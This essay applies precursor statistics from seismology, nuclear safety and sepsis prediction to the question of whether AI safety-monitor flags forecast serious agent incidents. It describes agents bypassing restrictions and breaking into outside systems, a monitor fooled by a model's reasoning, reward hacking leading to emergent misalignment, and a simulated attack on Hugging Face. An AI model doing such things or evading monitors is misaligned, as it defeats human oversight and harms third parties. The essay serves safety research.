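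For flags, let $c$ be the weekly probability of a target incident, $q$ the share of incidents with a flag of a given kind shortly before them, and $b$ the weekly probability of such a flag with no incident after it. Then

$$P(\text{incident follows} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{qc}{qc + b}$$

If each alarm in the 200-week example comes from one such flag, $c = 10/200 = 0.05$, $q = 0.4$ and $b = 16/200 = 0.08$. The formula gives $0.02/(0.02 + 0.08) = 20\%$, which matches the direct count of alarm weeks. Dividing that 20% by the 5% base rate gives the gain of 4 over a constant rate, and dividing it by the clustering baseline's 15% forecast gives a gain of 1.33.

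The formula is more useful when the three inputs come from different records, which makes direct counting impossible. After a company releases a new model, a few weeks of its log may be enough to estimate $b$, but the company would have to take $c$ and $q$ from older models and assume that they carry over. If a new detector flags twice as many harmless events of the same kind, $b$ rises to 0.16, and the formula gives an 11% chance that an incident follows any one flag, down from 20%.

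A burst of ordinary flags has a similar effect. Jones (1994), in *Foreshocks, aftershocks, and earthquake probabilities*, extended the formula to aftershocks of an earlier earthquake near the fault. These aftershocks make earthquakes that are not foreshocks more common, so any one earthquake is less likely to be a foreshock. But the earlier earthquake can also put stress on the major fault, which raises $P(C)$ and therefore the probability that any one earthquake is a foreshock. After a burst of flags, the company should likewise re-estimate $b$ and check whether the cause of the burst has also raised $c$.

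Seismologists have applied the formula at Parkfield, on the San Andreas Fault in California, where earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck six times between 1857 and 1966. Under a 1987 US Geological Survey plan, a magnitude 4.5 earthquake in the right spot could trigger the highest alert, which meant at least a 37% chance of the next large earthquake within three days. The agency declared such alerts in October 1992 and November 1993. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, used Agnew and Jones's formula and got a probability of 4% to 13%, depending on how large an area around the expected starting point they included.

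Part of the drop came from correcting the mathematics. The 1987 calculation had divided the rate of foreshocks by the rate of background earthquakes alone, instead of by the sum of both, so it could have produced probabilities above 100%. Michael and Jones also changed the inputs. They lowered the yearly probability of the mainshock from 15% to 10%, because the earthquake had not arrived when the earlier model predicted. They used a more recent record of background earthquakes, which included a rise in activity since October 1992. They also replaced Parkfield's own foreshock rate with the average for similar Californian faults, about 15%. Two of the last four Parkfield mainshocks had a large foreshock, but at the average rate, two or more out of four would happen 11% of the time by chance.

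A colleague had suggested reserving the highest alert for an exact repeat of the foreshock that came 17 minutes before the 1934 and 1966 mainshocks. Seismologists had recorded that foreshock only twice, and a mainshock followed both times, so the formula with $P(B) = 0$ gives a probability of 100%. But with only two cases, the 95% confidence interval is 16% to 100%. The same caution would apply to an unusual flag that preceded a company's only two serious incidents.

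A calculated probability can depend heavily on assumptions about rare events. On March 24, 2009, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas Fault. *Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics* compares two estimates of the chance that a magnitude 7 earthquake would follow within three days. A model of aftershock statistics gives 0.09%, while Agnew and Jones's method gives 4%, about 44 times as high. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether large earthquakes on the fault are as rare, relative to small ones, as the Gutenberg–Richter law implies. No comparable law relates the frequency of severe flags to that of mild ones, so estimates for AI incidents could differ at least as widely.

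### When there are only a few incidents

Gains calculated from small counts are very unstable. In one version of their Iranian forecast, Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues had 15 target earthquakes. When they shrank the alarm to about 8 of 18,000 grid cells, a single hit gave a gain of 152. They computed uncertainty in hit rates with *Clopper–Pearson intervals*, which contain every hit rate reasonably compatible with the count. For one hit out of 15, the 95% interval runs from 0.17% to 32%, so the gain could be from about 4 to over 700. They rejected gain as a way to choose thresholds and used the hit rate minus the alarm fraction instead.

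That difference is more stable, but it does not give the probability of an incident during an alarm, so the gain is still needed and should be reported with an interval. For four hits out of ten, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the hit rate is 12% to 74%. The gain is therefore between 1.2 and 7.4 over a constant rate, and between 0.4 and 2.5 over the clustering baseline. The risk during an alarm could be more than double what the clustering baseline forecasts, or less than half.

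The intervals are also too narrow if the incidents are not independent. If three of the four hits came from one faulty test environment, for example, the evidence is closer to two hits out of eight separate incidents, and the chance of doing at least that well with random alarms rises from 1.3% to 19%.

Waiting for more data may not be practical. If the true gain over the clustering baseline is 1.33, the company would need a much longer log to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The log would have to include enough alarms for the baseline to forecast about 65 incidents in them, instead of three. At the rate in the example, that would take more than 80 years. A gain of 4 over the baseline would be detectable far sooner, so a short log is only enough to detect strong precursors.

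### When there are none

The upper bound of about $3/n$ on the rate of events that have not yet happened comes from a short calculation. If each of $n$ independent alerts leads to a severe outcome with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

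Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. If none of 1,000 independent alerts was followed by a severe outcome, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% per alert on the rate of severe outcomes.

Data with no severe outcomes do not bound the gain, because the probability without the signal is also unknown. Suppose that twenty million sessions, including 1,000 with an alert, produce no severe outcome. The true rate could be one in 100 million for every session, with or without an alert, which makes the gain 1. It could also be one in a million for sessions with an alert and one in 100 million for the rest, which makes the gain about 100. The chance of seeing no severe outcomes is about 82% in both cases, so the data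 do not distinguish a useless signal from an excellent one. Dividing the upper bound of 0.3% per alert by the upper bound of one in 6.7 million per session gives 20,000, but this ratio is not an estimate of the gain.

The 0.3% bound is too low for OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, because many of them came from deliberate tests. The outcome of a test that someone staged and watched is weak evidence of what follows a real alert. If 600 of the alerts were tests, only 400 count, and the bound rises to 0.75%. If the monitor also recognizes only one in ten severe outcomes, the bound rises tenfold, to 7.5%.

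Alerts with a shared cause weaken the bound further. A thousand alerts from 50 distinct faults may carry little more information than 50 independent alerts, which would put the upper bound on the rate at about 6% even with no tests and a perfect monitor. OpenAI also passed the moderate alerts to people for review, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. If reviewers stopped some of the agents or repaired the faults behind the alerts, the count of zero comes from alerts that somebody acted on, and the rate could be higher after alerts that nobody reads.

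## What would a fair test of a proposed precursor look like?

In 2003 a team of seismologists claimed that its new method, *Reverse Tracing of Precursors* (RTP), had predicted two large earthquakes, one in Japan and one in California. The team kept issuing alarms and, from 2004, e-mailed them to a group of colleagues, which left a dated record that outsiders could score. Zechar and Zhuang (2010) scored the alarms in *Risk and return* and found that RTP did either far better or slightly worse than chance, depending on how they interpreted four of them.

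### The record of Reverse Tracing of Precursors

RTP looks for chains of earthquakes that lie close together in space and time. Around each long chain it calculates eight measures of recent activity over several time windows and compares them with 64 thresholds. If many of the measures are above their thresholds, RTP declares an alarm for the surrounding area, usually for nine months. By 2009 it had produced 29 alarms in five regions, where 14 earthquakes large enough to count as targets had occurred.

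Zechar and Zhuang treated each alarm as a bet of one credit. RTP lost the credit if no target earthquake came and won $(1-p)/p$ credits if one did, where $p$ is the alarm's chance of success under a Poisson process with the area's historical rate. A successful alarm wins 4 credits if its chance was 20% and 49 if its chance was 2%, so a forecaster without skill breaks even on average. To see how well luck alone could do, they also simulated a million gamblers who bet for or against each alarm at random, using the same probabilities.

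| | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms scored | 29 | 26 |
| Successful alarms | 6 | 2 |
| Successes expected under the Poisson model | 2.3 | 1.95 |
| Credits won or lost | +84.4 | −4.15 |
| Simulated gamblers who did better | fewer than 0.01% | about 94% |

The two readings differ only in four alarms. The team first presented the 2003 Japanese alarm as a fit to an earthquake that had already happened, and gave no duration or magnitude range for the next one. The Californian alarm was a memo that gave no time window or target. An Italian alarm specified magnitude 5.5 or more on one scale, but the earthquake that followed measured 5.2 on that scale and 5.7 on another. The team declared the fourth alarm, also in Japan, after the earthquake it was supposed to predict, because the data had arrived late. The Californian alarm and the late Japanese one together earned 80 credits.

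On the strict reading, RTP had a gain of only about 1, even over a constant rate. The scoring was lenient about misses. Seven of the 14 target earthquakes fell outside every alarm, but they did not lower RTP's score because its predictions included no statements that an area was safe, and Zechar and Zhuang did not want to invent any. They also could not tell whether the RTP team had changed the method's settings along the way.

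### A protocol

A company that wants to test a precursor can avoid these disputes by writing down six things before it sees any of the data it will score, and giving a dated copy to someone outside the team:

1. The target incident. For example, an agent gains access to an outside organization's system without permission. A reviewer who can't see the alarms decides which events qualify and when each one began.
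2. The signal and its threshold, such as three flags for bypassing a restriction, from three different sessions, within 24 hours. The monitor's version belongs here too, since an upgrade changes what it flags.
3. The alarm. It might start when the flags reach staff and last seven days. The rule has to state whether new flags extend it.
4. The clustering baseline, including how often the company will refit it.
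5. A simple rival, which raises an alarm of the same length after every flag.
6. The end of the test, as a date or a number of incidents, and the calculation that will decide the result. A team that checks every month and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one by luck.

A program then applies the rule to new data, and nobody adjusts the rule. At the end, the company publishes every alarm, successful or not, and every incident that happened outside an alarm.

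The rival will usually keep alarms on longer than the proposed signal, which gives it an unfair advantage. Luen and Stark mention a version that tosses a weighted coin after each event and raises an alarm only on heads. The company can weight the coin so that both rules cover the same amount of exposure. If the signal and its rival then catch equally many incidents, the signal predicts incidents no better than the clustering of flags does.

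When incidents are rare, testing a precursor on new ones takes years. The usual substitute is a *pseudo-prospective* test, in which analysts step through an old record and make each forecast using only the data available at that point. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) used this method to compare two versions of ETAS over 288 monthly windows. But the analysts already know roughly what happened, and this can influence which signal they choose to test.

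The closest AI precedent is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They registered their forecasts, scoring rule and measurement window before release. They tested forecasts of rates, not warnings of single incidents, but most of the protocol would also apply to a test of a precursor.

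The choice of baseline mattered a great deal. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, a naive forecast that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model did about as well, and the simulation showed no advantage over it in the registered test ($p = 0.66$). The simulation beat the naive forecast mainly where rates had changed by half or more, doing so in 8 of 11 such categories.

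They also disclosed their amendments. They improved the simulation after release, but filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two errors that had each made a baseline look worse than it was. Correcting one raised the $p$-value for a comparison with a weaker baseline from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer call that result confirmatory.

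### Searching backwards from incidents

Investigators usually start from an incident and look for what came before it. Suppose they find that an agent had tried to get around a restriction in the week before 8 of 10 incidents. If agents do that in 80% of all weeks, an incident is no more likely after a week with the signal than after a week without it, which is a gain of 1. To find this out, investigators also have to count the signal in weeks that weren't followed by an incident.

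Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, found a subtler version of the problem in ecology. As a population nears a tipping point, ecologists expect it to fluctuate more widely and each measurement to resemble the previous one more closely. Boettiger and Hastings simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, so that none was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Among those 266, the warning signs rose before the collapse more often than in a random sample of the simulations.

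A population can collapse by chance only through a run of losses, and such a run increases the variation in its size and makes successive values more alike. These signs can therefore precede a real collapse even when conditions are not deteriorating. In a log of AI behavior, an unlucky run of errors that ends in an incident would look like a system getting steadily worse, even if every session carried the same risk. Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system, including the copies in which nothing happens.

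Scoring can introduce a similar bias after the data are complete. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied software that repeatedly scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only the highest score before onset, but 0.62 when they used every score, as a doctor on the ward sees them. Someone who judges a monitor by only the most alarming flag before each AI incident will overrate it in the same way.

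### Trying many signals

If a company tests 20 useless signals at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Each variant of a signal counts separately, so five kinds of flag, three thresholds and four alarm lengths make 60 signals.

The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of rules tested. In the 200-week log from the previous section, the clustering baseline places 30% of the incidents inside alarms, and a single rule passes if at least six of the ten incidents fall inside its alarms. With 20 rules, the significance level drops from 5% to 0.25%, and the best-performing rule needs at least eight.

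This correction can make success nearly impossible when there are many candidates, so it helps to search in one part of the data and test in another. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) develops rules for silencing false alarms in intensive care. When it corrected for every rule under consideration, only 1 of 15 trials yielded a rule that met the safety standard. When it chose the candidates using separate data, 8 of the 15 did. A company with ten incidents has hardly enough to split, but it can search for signals in the records of old models and test a single candidate on the next model.

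### Detection and forewarning

An agent might scan an outside company's network twenty minutes before breaking into it. A flag on the scan is useful if someone can stop the agent in time, but it *detects* an incident that has already begun, whereas a *forewarning* comes before the incident starts. If two of the four hits in the 200-week log were detections of this kind, only two forewarnings would remain, fewer than the three the baseline forecasts.

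This distinction can matter in hospitals. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that an early sepsis model from Epic, a hospital records company, had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, after researchers removed predictions made once staff had begun to plan treatment. The model had apparently been picking up the doctors' suspicions. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two emergency departments, the median alert came 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

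The problem can be small. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that an updated sepsis model's performance fell by only about 0.02 when it was judged against the moment clinicians first acted, and that its median lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across hospitals. Each signal therefore needs to be checked separately.

The check requires setting each incident's start time without using the signal. Yang and colleagues propose that reviewers read each record as it stood at a series of fixed times, without knowing how it ended, and with uneventful records mixed in. The incident's start lies between the last time they see nothing wrong and the first time they see a problem. A flag before that interval counts as a forewarning, but if it falls inside the interval, the check can't determine whether it came before the start.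 For AI agents, reviewers could read transcripts cut off at successive steps.

A fair test should date each flag from when it reached staff. OpenAI's internal monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes after it ends, so its flags can warn staff only of incidents in later sessions, however early the suspicious step occurred.

### When staff act on the alarm

When a company acts on a warning, its logs can't be used to determine whether a serious incident would have followed if it hadn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and other safeguards, and then restored limited access.

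This spoils the measurement, because a signal looks worse the better staff respond to it. Suppose staff had paused the agents during five of the 20 alarm weeks in the 200-week log, and so prevented three of the four incidents. The log would then show one hit, and the gain over the baseline would be 0.33 instead of 1.33. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes medical risk scores with this problem as "victims of their own success". Retraining a warning system on such a log would teach it to ignore the signals that had worked best.

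Responding to a flag can also make a precursor look more predictive than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) examines models that stay accurate after deployment while the decisions based on them do harm. If staff respond to a flag by stopping an agent halfway through a database change, and the half-finished change causes an outage, the outage will count as a successful prediction.

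The company can at least report a range. With one hit and five paused weeks, the alarms would have had between one and six hits if nobody had intervened, so the gain is between 0.33 and 2. Narrowing that range would require more evidence.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the complete state of simulated robot arms at regular points during 1,562 attempts at a task. It then restarted from those points 128,340 times, sometimes letting the robot continue and sometimes making it carry out a recovery maneuver. Before relying on the results, the study checked that a restart with no added randomness reproduced the original attempt. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed attempts contained a point from which the robot, left alone, would probably have succeeded at least half the time. The outcome after a single alarm is therefore weak evidence about that alarm, and many replays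 from the same point give stronger evidence.

Replays of AI agents can be much less accurate. Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but found 35.2, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. In a later experiment with coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones then did no better than chance.

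A realistic test can still use the wrong cases. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a few environments in which the paused model had misbehaved. That shows whether the safeguards catch known failures. To measure how well a precursor predicts incidents, the company would also have to replay environments in which a flag was raised but no incident followed.

For mild flags, staff could toss a coin to decide whether to pause the agent or only watch it. As Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, the cases left alone by chance give an unbiased measure of the predictor. Cases that staff chose to leave alone would give a biased one, because staff tend to leave the harmless-looking ones.

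If staff leave only half of the 20 alarms alone, the sample is smaller, and the baseline forecasts 1.5 incidents in it instead of three. Chen and colleagues recover some of the lost information by reweighting the cases that did get a response, but this requires an estimate of how much the response helped. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the size of the untouched group as a trade-off between the accuracy of later predictions and the harm to those who go without a response. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) adds that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit to the group. A company could reasonably choose at random whether to respond when an agent keeps retrying a blocked command, but not when an agent has found a stranger's passwords.

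When staff stop a case, they can record how far it had gone: the agent looked for a way around a restriction, found one, used it, reached an outside system, or changed something there. Suppose one in five agents that use a workaround go on to reach an outside system when nobody intervenes. Ten cases stopped at the workaround stage then count as about two prevented incidents. This assumes that the stopped cases were like the ones nobody stopped. Staff probably stop the worst-looking cases, which would make two an underestimate.

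### How many incidents does a test need?

The binomial test that Zechar and Jordan use for a single alarm rule gives the number of incidents needed to test a signal that doubles the probability of an incident over the clustering baseline (a gain of 2). For a given number of incidents, the analyst finds the smallest number of hits that a useless rule would reach at most 5% of the time. The test needs enough incidents that a rule with a gain of 2 would reach that threshold at least 80% of the time.

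| Share of incidents the baseline places inside alarms | Incidents needed | Hits needed to pass | Time at one incident every 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 9 | 6.5 years |
| 10% | 78 | 13 | 30 years |

The precise alarms that staff would prefer are harder to test, because few incidents fall inside them whether or not they have predictive value. Both figures assume that incidents are independent and that a single rule was fixed in advance. Correcting for 20 rules roughly doubles the figure of 17. Anthropic has four known incidents, far fewer than either figure.

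### Pooling and milder targets

Four companies with similar logs could collect 17 incidents in under two years. Pooling logs from several companies, or from successive models at one company, assumes that the signal has the same gain in all of them. Base rates may differ, as long as the test uses a separate baseline for each log.

Without separate baselines, pooling data from different models can make flags look predictive when they aren't. Suppose one model has flags in 50% of weeks and incidents in 10%, while another has flags in 5% and incidents in 1%, and the flags predict nothing in either model. Over 100 weeks of each, the weeks with flags have a 9.2% chance of an incident, compared with 5.5% for all weeks. The apparent gain of 1.67 arises only because one model has more flags and more incidents than the other.

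We don't yet know whether gains carry over between models, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained one small model to predict when AI agents would fail at a task. Its predictions carried over fairly well, with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.98 for agents built on three different models. But the effect of acting on those predictions varied. On a set of questions, interrupting the agents lowered task success by about 26 percentage points for one model and almost not at all for another. Pooling logs from different models is therefore riskier when staff intervened than when they only watched.

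Pooling logs across companies adds the assumption that "flag" and "incident" mean the same thing everywhere, though each company has its own monitor and severity scale. It also assumes that companies contribute their logs regardless of what the logs show. If only companies with a striking success take part, the pooled data will again be selected by outcome.

The other way to get more data is to predict something milder, such as an agent bypassing a restriction without doing harm. If these events are 50 times as common as the target incident, 17 of them will occur in about seven weeks. Staff can also let more of them proceed, which reduces the distortion from interventions. This adds the assumption that whatever precedes the mild events also precedes the severe ones.

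Seismologists also extrapolate from smaller events to larger ones, with more support. Five of the 29 RTP alarms covered areas with no past earthquake of the target size. For four of them, Zechar and Zhuang counted earthquakes one magnitude smaller and divided by ten, as the Gutenberg–Richter law suggests. The fifth area had none of these smaller earthquakes either, so they had to pick a rate arbitrarily. Luen and Stark doubt that such scaling laws hold for small regions, even for earthquakes. A company could at least check whether the signal's gain stays about the same from mild to moderate events. If it shrinks, there is little reason to expect it to hold for severe events.

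## What would make a signal a real precursor?

Few companies will ever have the 17 incidents needed to test even a strong signal fairly, so staff will often have to judge a proposed precursor by its mechanism. People can mean different things when they call a signal a precursor. Suppose a monitor flags agents that search for passwords their task doesn't need, and the target incident is a break-in to an outside system. The weakest claim is that break-ins follow such searches more often than the clustering baseline forecasts. A stronger claim is that searches and break-ins share a cause, such as a task that agents can't finish by permitted means. The strongest claim is that the search is a step toward the break-in, because the agent uses the password it finds.

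| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it gives staff |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents follow the signal more often than the baseline forecasts | A fixed rule, scored on new data | A forecast |
| The signal and the incidents share a cause | Removing the cause makes both rarer | A fault to repair |
| The signal is a step toward the incident | Blocking only that step makes incidents rarer | A place to intervene |

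For forecasting, a signal counts as a precursor if incidents follow it more often than the baseline predicts, even if nobody can explain why. Sharing a cause with incidents doesn't by itself make a signal a precursor. If every agent runs on the same reckless model, the recklessness produces both flags and incidents, but an incident is no more likely on a day with a flag than on any other day.

Even a step that every incident requires can be nearly useless for forecasting. Its hit rate is 100%, so its gain over a constant rate is 1 divided by the share of sessions that contain it. Every break-in needs a network connection, but if 80% of sessions open one, the gain is only 1.25. A necessary step that occurs in one session in 1,000 has a gain of 1,000.

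Knowing how a signal could lead to an incident narrows the list of signals worth testing and gives some reason to expect that a gain in prediction measured on one model will hold for the next. It can't replace counting how often incidents follow the signal. Anthropic uses the phrase "early warning signs" for failures it produced in simulations, including covert changes to code and help with fraud. Anthropic says these are not real-world incidents, so they are evidence of what models can do, but not of how often an incident follows.

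### A failed safeguard

Nuclear engineers have worked longest on signals of this kind. A reactor has several layers of protection against core damage, which occurs when the fuel overheats and starts to break down. When one layer fails, the core usually isn't damaged, but fewer layers remain to protect it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scores such failures in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The NRC set up the program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The score is the probability that the event would have led to core damage. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two ways to calculate it. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability of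 core damage given that disruption and everything else that was out of order. If a safeguard was broken but was not needed during that time, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while it was broken.

An event counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million. For disruptions, the threshold is higher at some plants, so that routine shutdowns don't qualify. A score of one in 10,000 makes a precursor "important", and one in 1,000 makes it "significant", which means the NRC reports it to Congress.

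The storm that hit the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa on August 10, 2020 shows how the scoring works. According to Hunter (2021), *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, winds of probably close to 130 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power sources. The plant's two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems until outside power returned about 25 hours later. Debris clogged a strainer in the water supply that cools one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer.

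Hunter, an analyst at the NRC, used a computer model of the plant in which he treated the loss of power as certain and gave the equipment that had worked its usual chance of failing. The resulting probability of core damage was 8 in 10,000. In the most likely sequence, which accounted for about 35% of that probability, both generators fail, both systems that pump water into the reactor at high pressure fail, and operators can't restore power within 30 minutes. Without the plant's portable backup equipment, the probability of core damage would have been about ten times as high.

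The result depends on the model's assumptions. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* gives the storm a preliminary score of one in 1,000, which would have made it the first "significant" precursor since 2002, but the final score fell just short.

The method can score an accident that has never happened because it breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. Nobody can count core damage after storms, but engineers can count how often diesel generators fail to start. A company could do the same for its agents:

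$$P(\text{incident} \mid \text{event}) = f_1 \times f_2 \times f_3$$

Here each $f$ is the probability that a remaining barrier fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Suppose an agent escapes from its test environment, and three barriers remain between it and a serious break-in. A blocking monitor misses 10% of such cases, the outside system's own defenses fail 20% of the time, and staff fail to step in 5% of the time. The probability of a break-in is $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.05$, or one in 1,000. If the monitor is off, the probability rises to one in 100, even though the flag for the escape looks the same.

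The condition "given that the earlier ones have failed" matters because one cause can defeat several barriers. For the strainers at Duane Arnold, the figure Hunter used implies that about one clogging event in eight would block both. Two barriers that each fail one time in 100 would fail together one time in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but about one time in 800 if one in eight of those failures disabled both.

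AI monitors have a similar weakness. In one of its four incidents, Anthropic found that its offline monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. The model's stated reason for acting also disabled the monitor as a barrier, so multiplying the model's usual rate of harmful attempts by the monitor's usual miss rate would have greatly underestimated the risk.

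A failed safeguard often gives warning late because it can go unnoticed for months. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024, drawn from 165 event reports filed by nuclear plants and one inspection finding. Eight of the ten were safeguards that had been broken for between three months and a year, and most of the period of raised risk was over by the time anyone knew about it. One of the eight was a pressure relief valve at the South Texas plant that would not open, which added 3 in a million to the plant's risk over a year. If the plant's ordinary risk were 10 in a million a year, that would be a gain of 1.3, from 10 to 13 in a million. An AI company whose network isolation has failed also runs a raised risk without knowing it until somebody tests the isolation, so regular tests of safeguards may give earlier warning than flags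 on what the agents do.

The number of precursors is also a poor measure of total risk. The NRC found 74 between 2015 and 2024, its lowest ten-year total, with no significant trend. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the risk from all 74. A company that reports the number of safeguard failures per month, without scoring the risk of each, could overlook the most serious one.

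### A shift toward more severe flags

The clustering baseline treats severity as independent of past flags, so a shift toward more severe flags before an incident would be information that it lacks. Seismologists have looked for such a shift in the *b-value*, which describes the balance between small and large earthquakes. If $N$ is the number of earthquakes of magnitude $m$ or more, the Gutenberg–Richter law states that

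$$\log_{10} N = a - b\,m$$

where $a$ depends on how active the region is. The usual tenfold drop with each step up in magnitude corresponds to $b = 1$, and a lower value means that large earthquakes are relatively more common. If a catalog includes everything from magnitude 2 upward, a drop in $b$ from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the share of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more from one in 10,000 to about one in 4,000, even if the total number stays the same.

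Biondini and colleagues cite studies that associate low b-values with high stress in the rock, which is a physical reason to expect a drop before a strong earthquake. Most studies of past earthquakes that they review found low values before strong ones, although a few found the opposite.

The best-known use of the idea is the foreshock traffic light, which Gulia and Wiemer proposed in *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks* (2019). After a large earthquake, the system compares the b-value of the earthquakes that follow with the area's earlier b-value. Ordinary aftershocks tend to have a higher b-value, so a rise of at least 10% gives a green light. A fall of at least 10% gives a red light, meaning an even larger earthquake may follow, and anything in between gives yellow. Gulia and Wiemer tested the rule on 58 past sequences and reported an accuracy of 95%.

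Accuracy is a poor measure here because a larger earthquake follows a large one only about 5% of the time. A light that always showed green would be right about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the rule. The rule also leaves a lot to judgment. Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky applied it in 2020 to new sequences in Ridgecrest, California, and in Puerto Rico. At Ridgecrest, the b-value suggested raised risk before the largest earthquake, but the result depended strongly on the analyst's choices, and most reasonable combinations gave an ambiguous light. In Puerto Rico, the b-value was low before the largest earthquake and stayed low afterward, although under the rule it should have risen.

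In Italy, Biondini and colleagues tested a simpler version, which raises an alarm whenever the b-value drops below a threshold. They chose the threshold using earthquakes from 1990 to 2004 and tested it on those from 2005 to 2022. In the earlier comparison, the b-value beat ETAS only when alarms were rare. The result comes from only 34 target earthquakes, so it is modest support for the idea that shifts in severity add predictive information beyond clustering.

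Missing data can produce a false signal. Just after a large earthquake, detectors miss many small ones, which lowers the apparent b-value just when a false red light would cause the most alarm. Biondini and colleagues therefore used only earthquakes that were larger than the one before, because detectors that had just picked up the smaller one would probably have picked up the larger one too. This makes the estimate less precise. In a window of 150 earthquakes, only about 75 are larger than their predecessor, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 12% in the b-value. A 10% drop, enough for a red light, could easily be noise.

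A company has the same difficulty with far fewer flags. Suppose 10% of its flags are normally serious, but five of the 20 flags in a new burst are serious. Chance alone produces five or more about 4% of the time, so a company with 25 such bursts a year should expect to see this once. It would need about 70 flags to have an 80% chance of detecting that the share has doubled. It also has to compare flags from the same type of task and the same version of the monitor. If flags from hacking exercises are more often serious than others, the overall share of serious flags will rise in a week with more exercises, even if nothing has changed within any type of task.

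Even if flags really did shift from mild to moderate, a company could not infer how much the rate of the worst incidents had changed, because AI severity levels have no counterpart to the Gutenberg–Richter law. The company would have to measure the link between moderate and severe acts in some other way.

### A disposition that spreads

A mild flag could also be a warning if the learned tendency that caused it produces severe acts too. Researchers have studied this mostly with *reward hacking*, in which a model games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

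Models easily learn to game their tasks. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained models on four games that each contained a loophole, and the models often learned to exploit it without being told to. If nearly every model games its tasks, gaming does little to help forecasters identify the dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) distinguishes two ways such training can go wrong. In *direct misalignment*, the model repeats in real use the behavior that training rewarded, such as faking test results. In *emergent misalignment*, rewarding one narrow behavior produces different and possibly more dangerous behavior elsewhere. A flag for faked test results would signal a coming break-in only if training caused emergent misalignment.

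Experiments have produced the wider effect. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, describes one in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to hack and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, and sabotage research.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a simulation that went further toward a serious incident. It imitated parts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, with deliberately simple security holes so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The model had to find a hidden piece of text, and the only way was to break into a package manager, upload a malicious dataset to a simulated Hugging Face, use it to steal an access token, and read a private dataset. Along the way, the model could find notes from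 other agents that explained how to do this.

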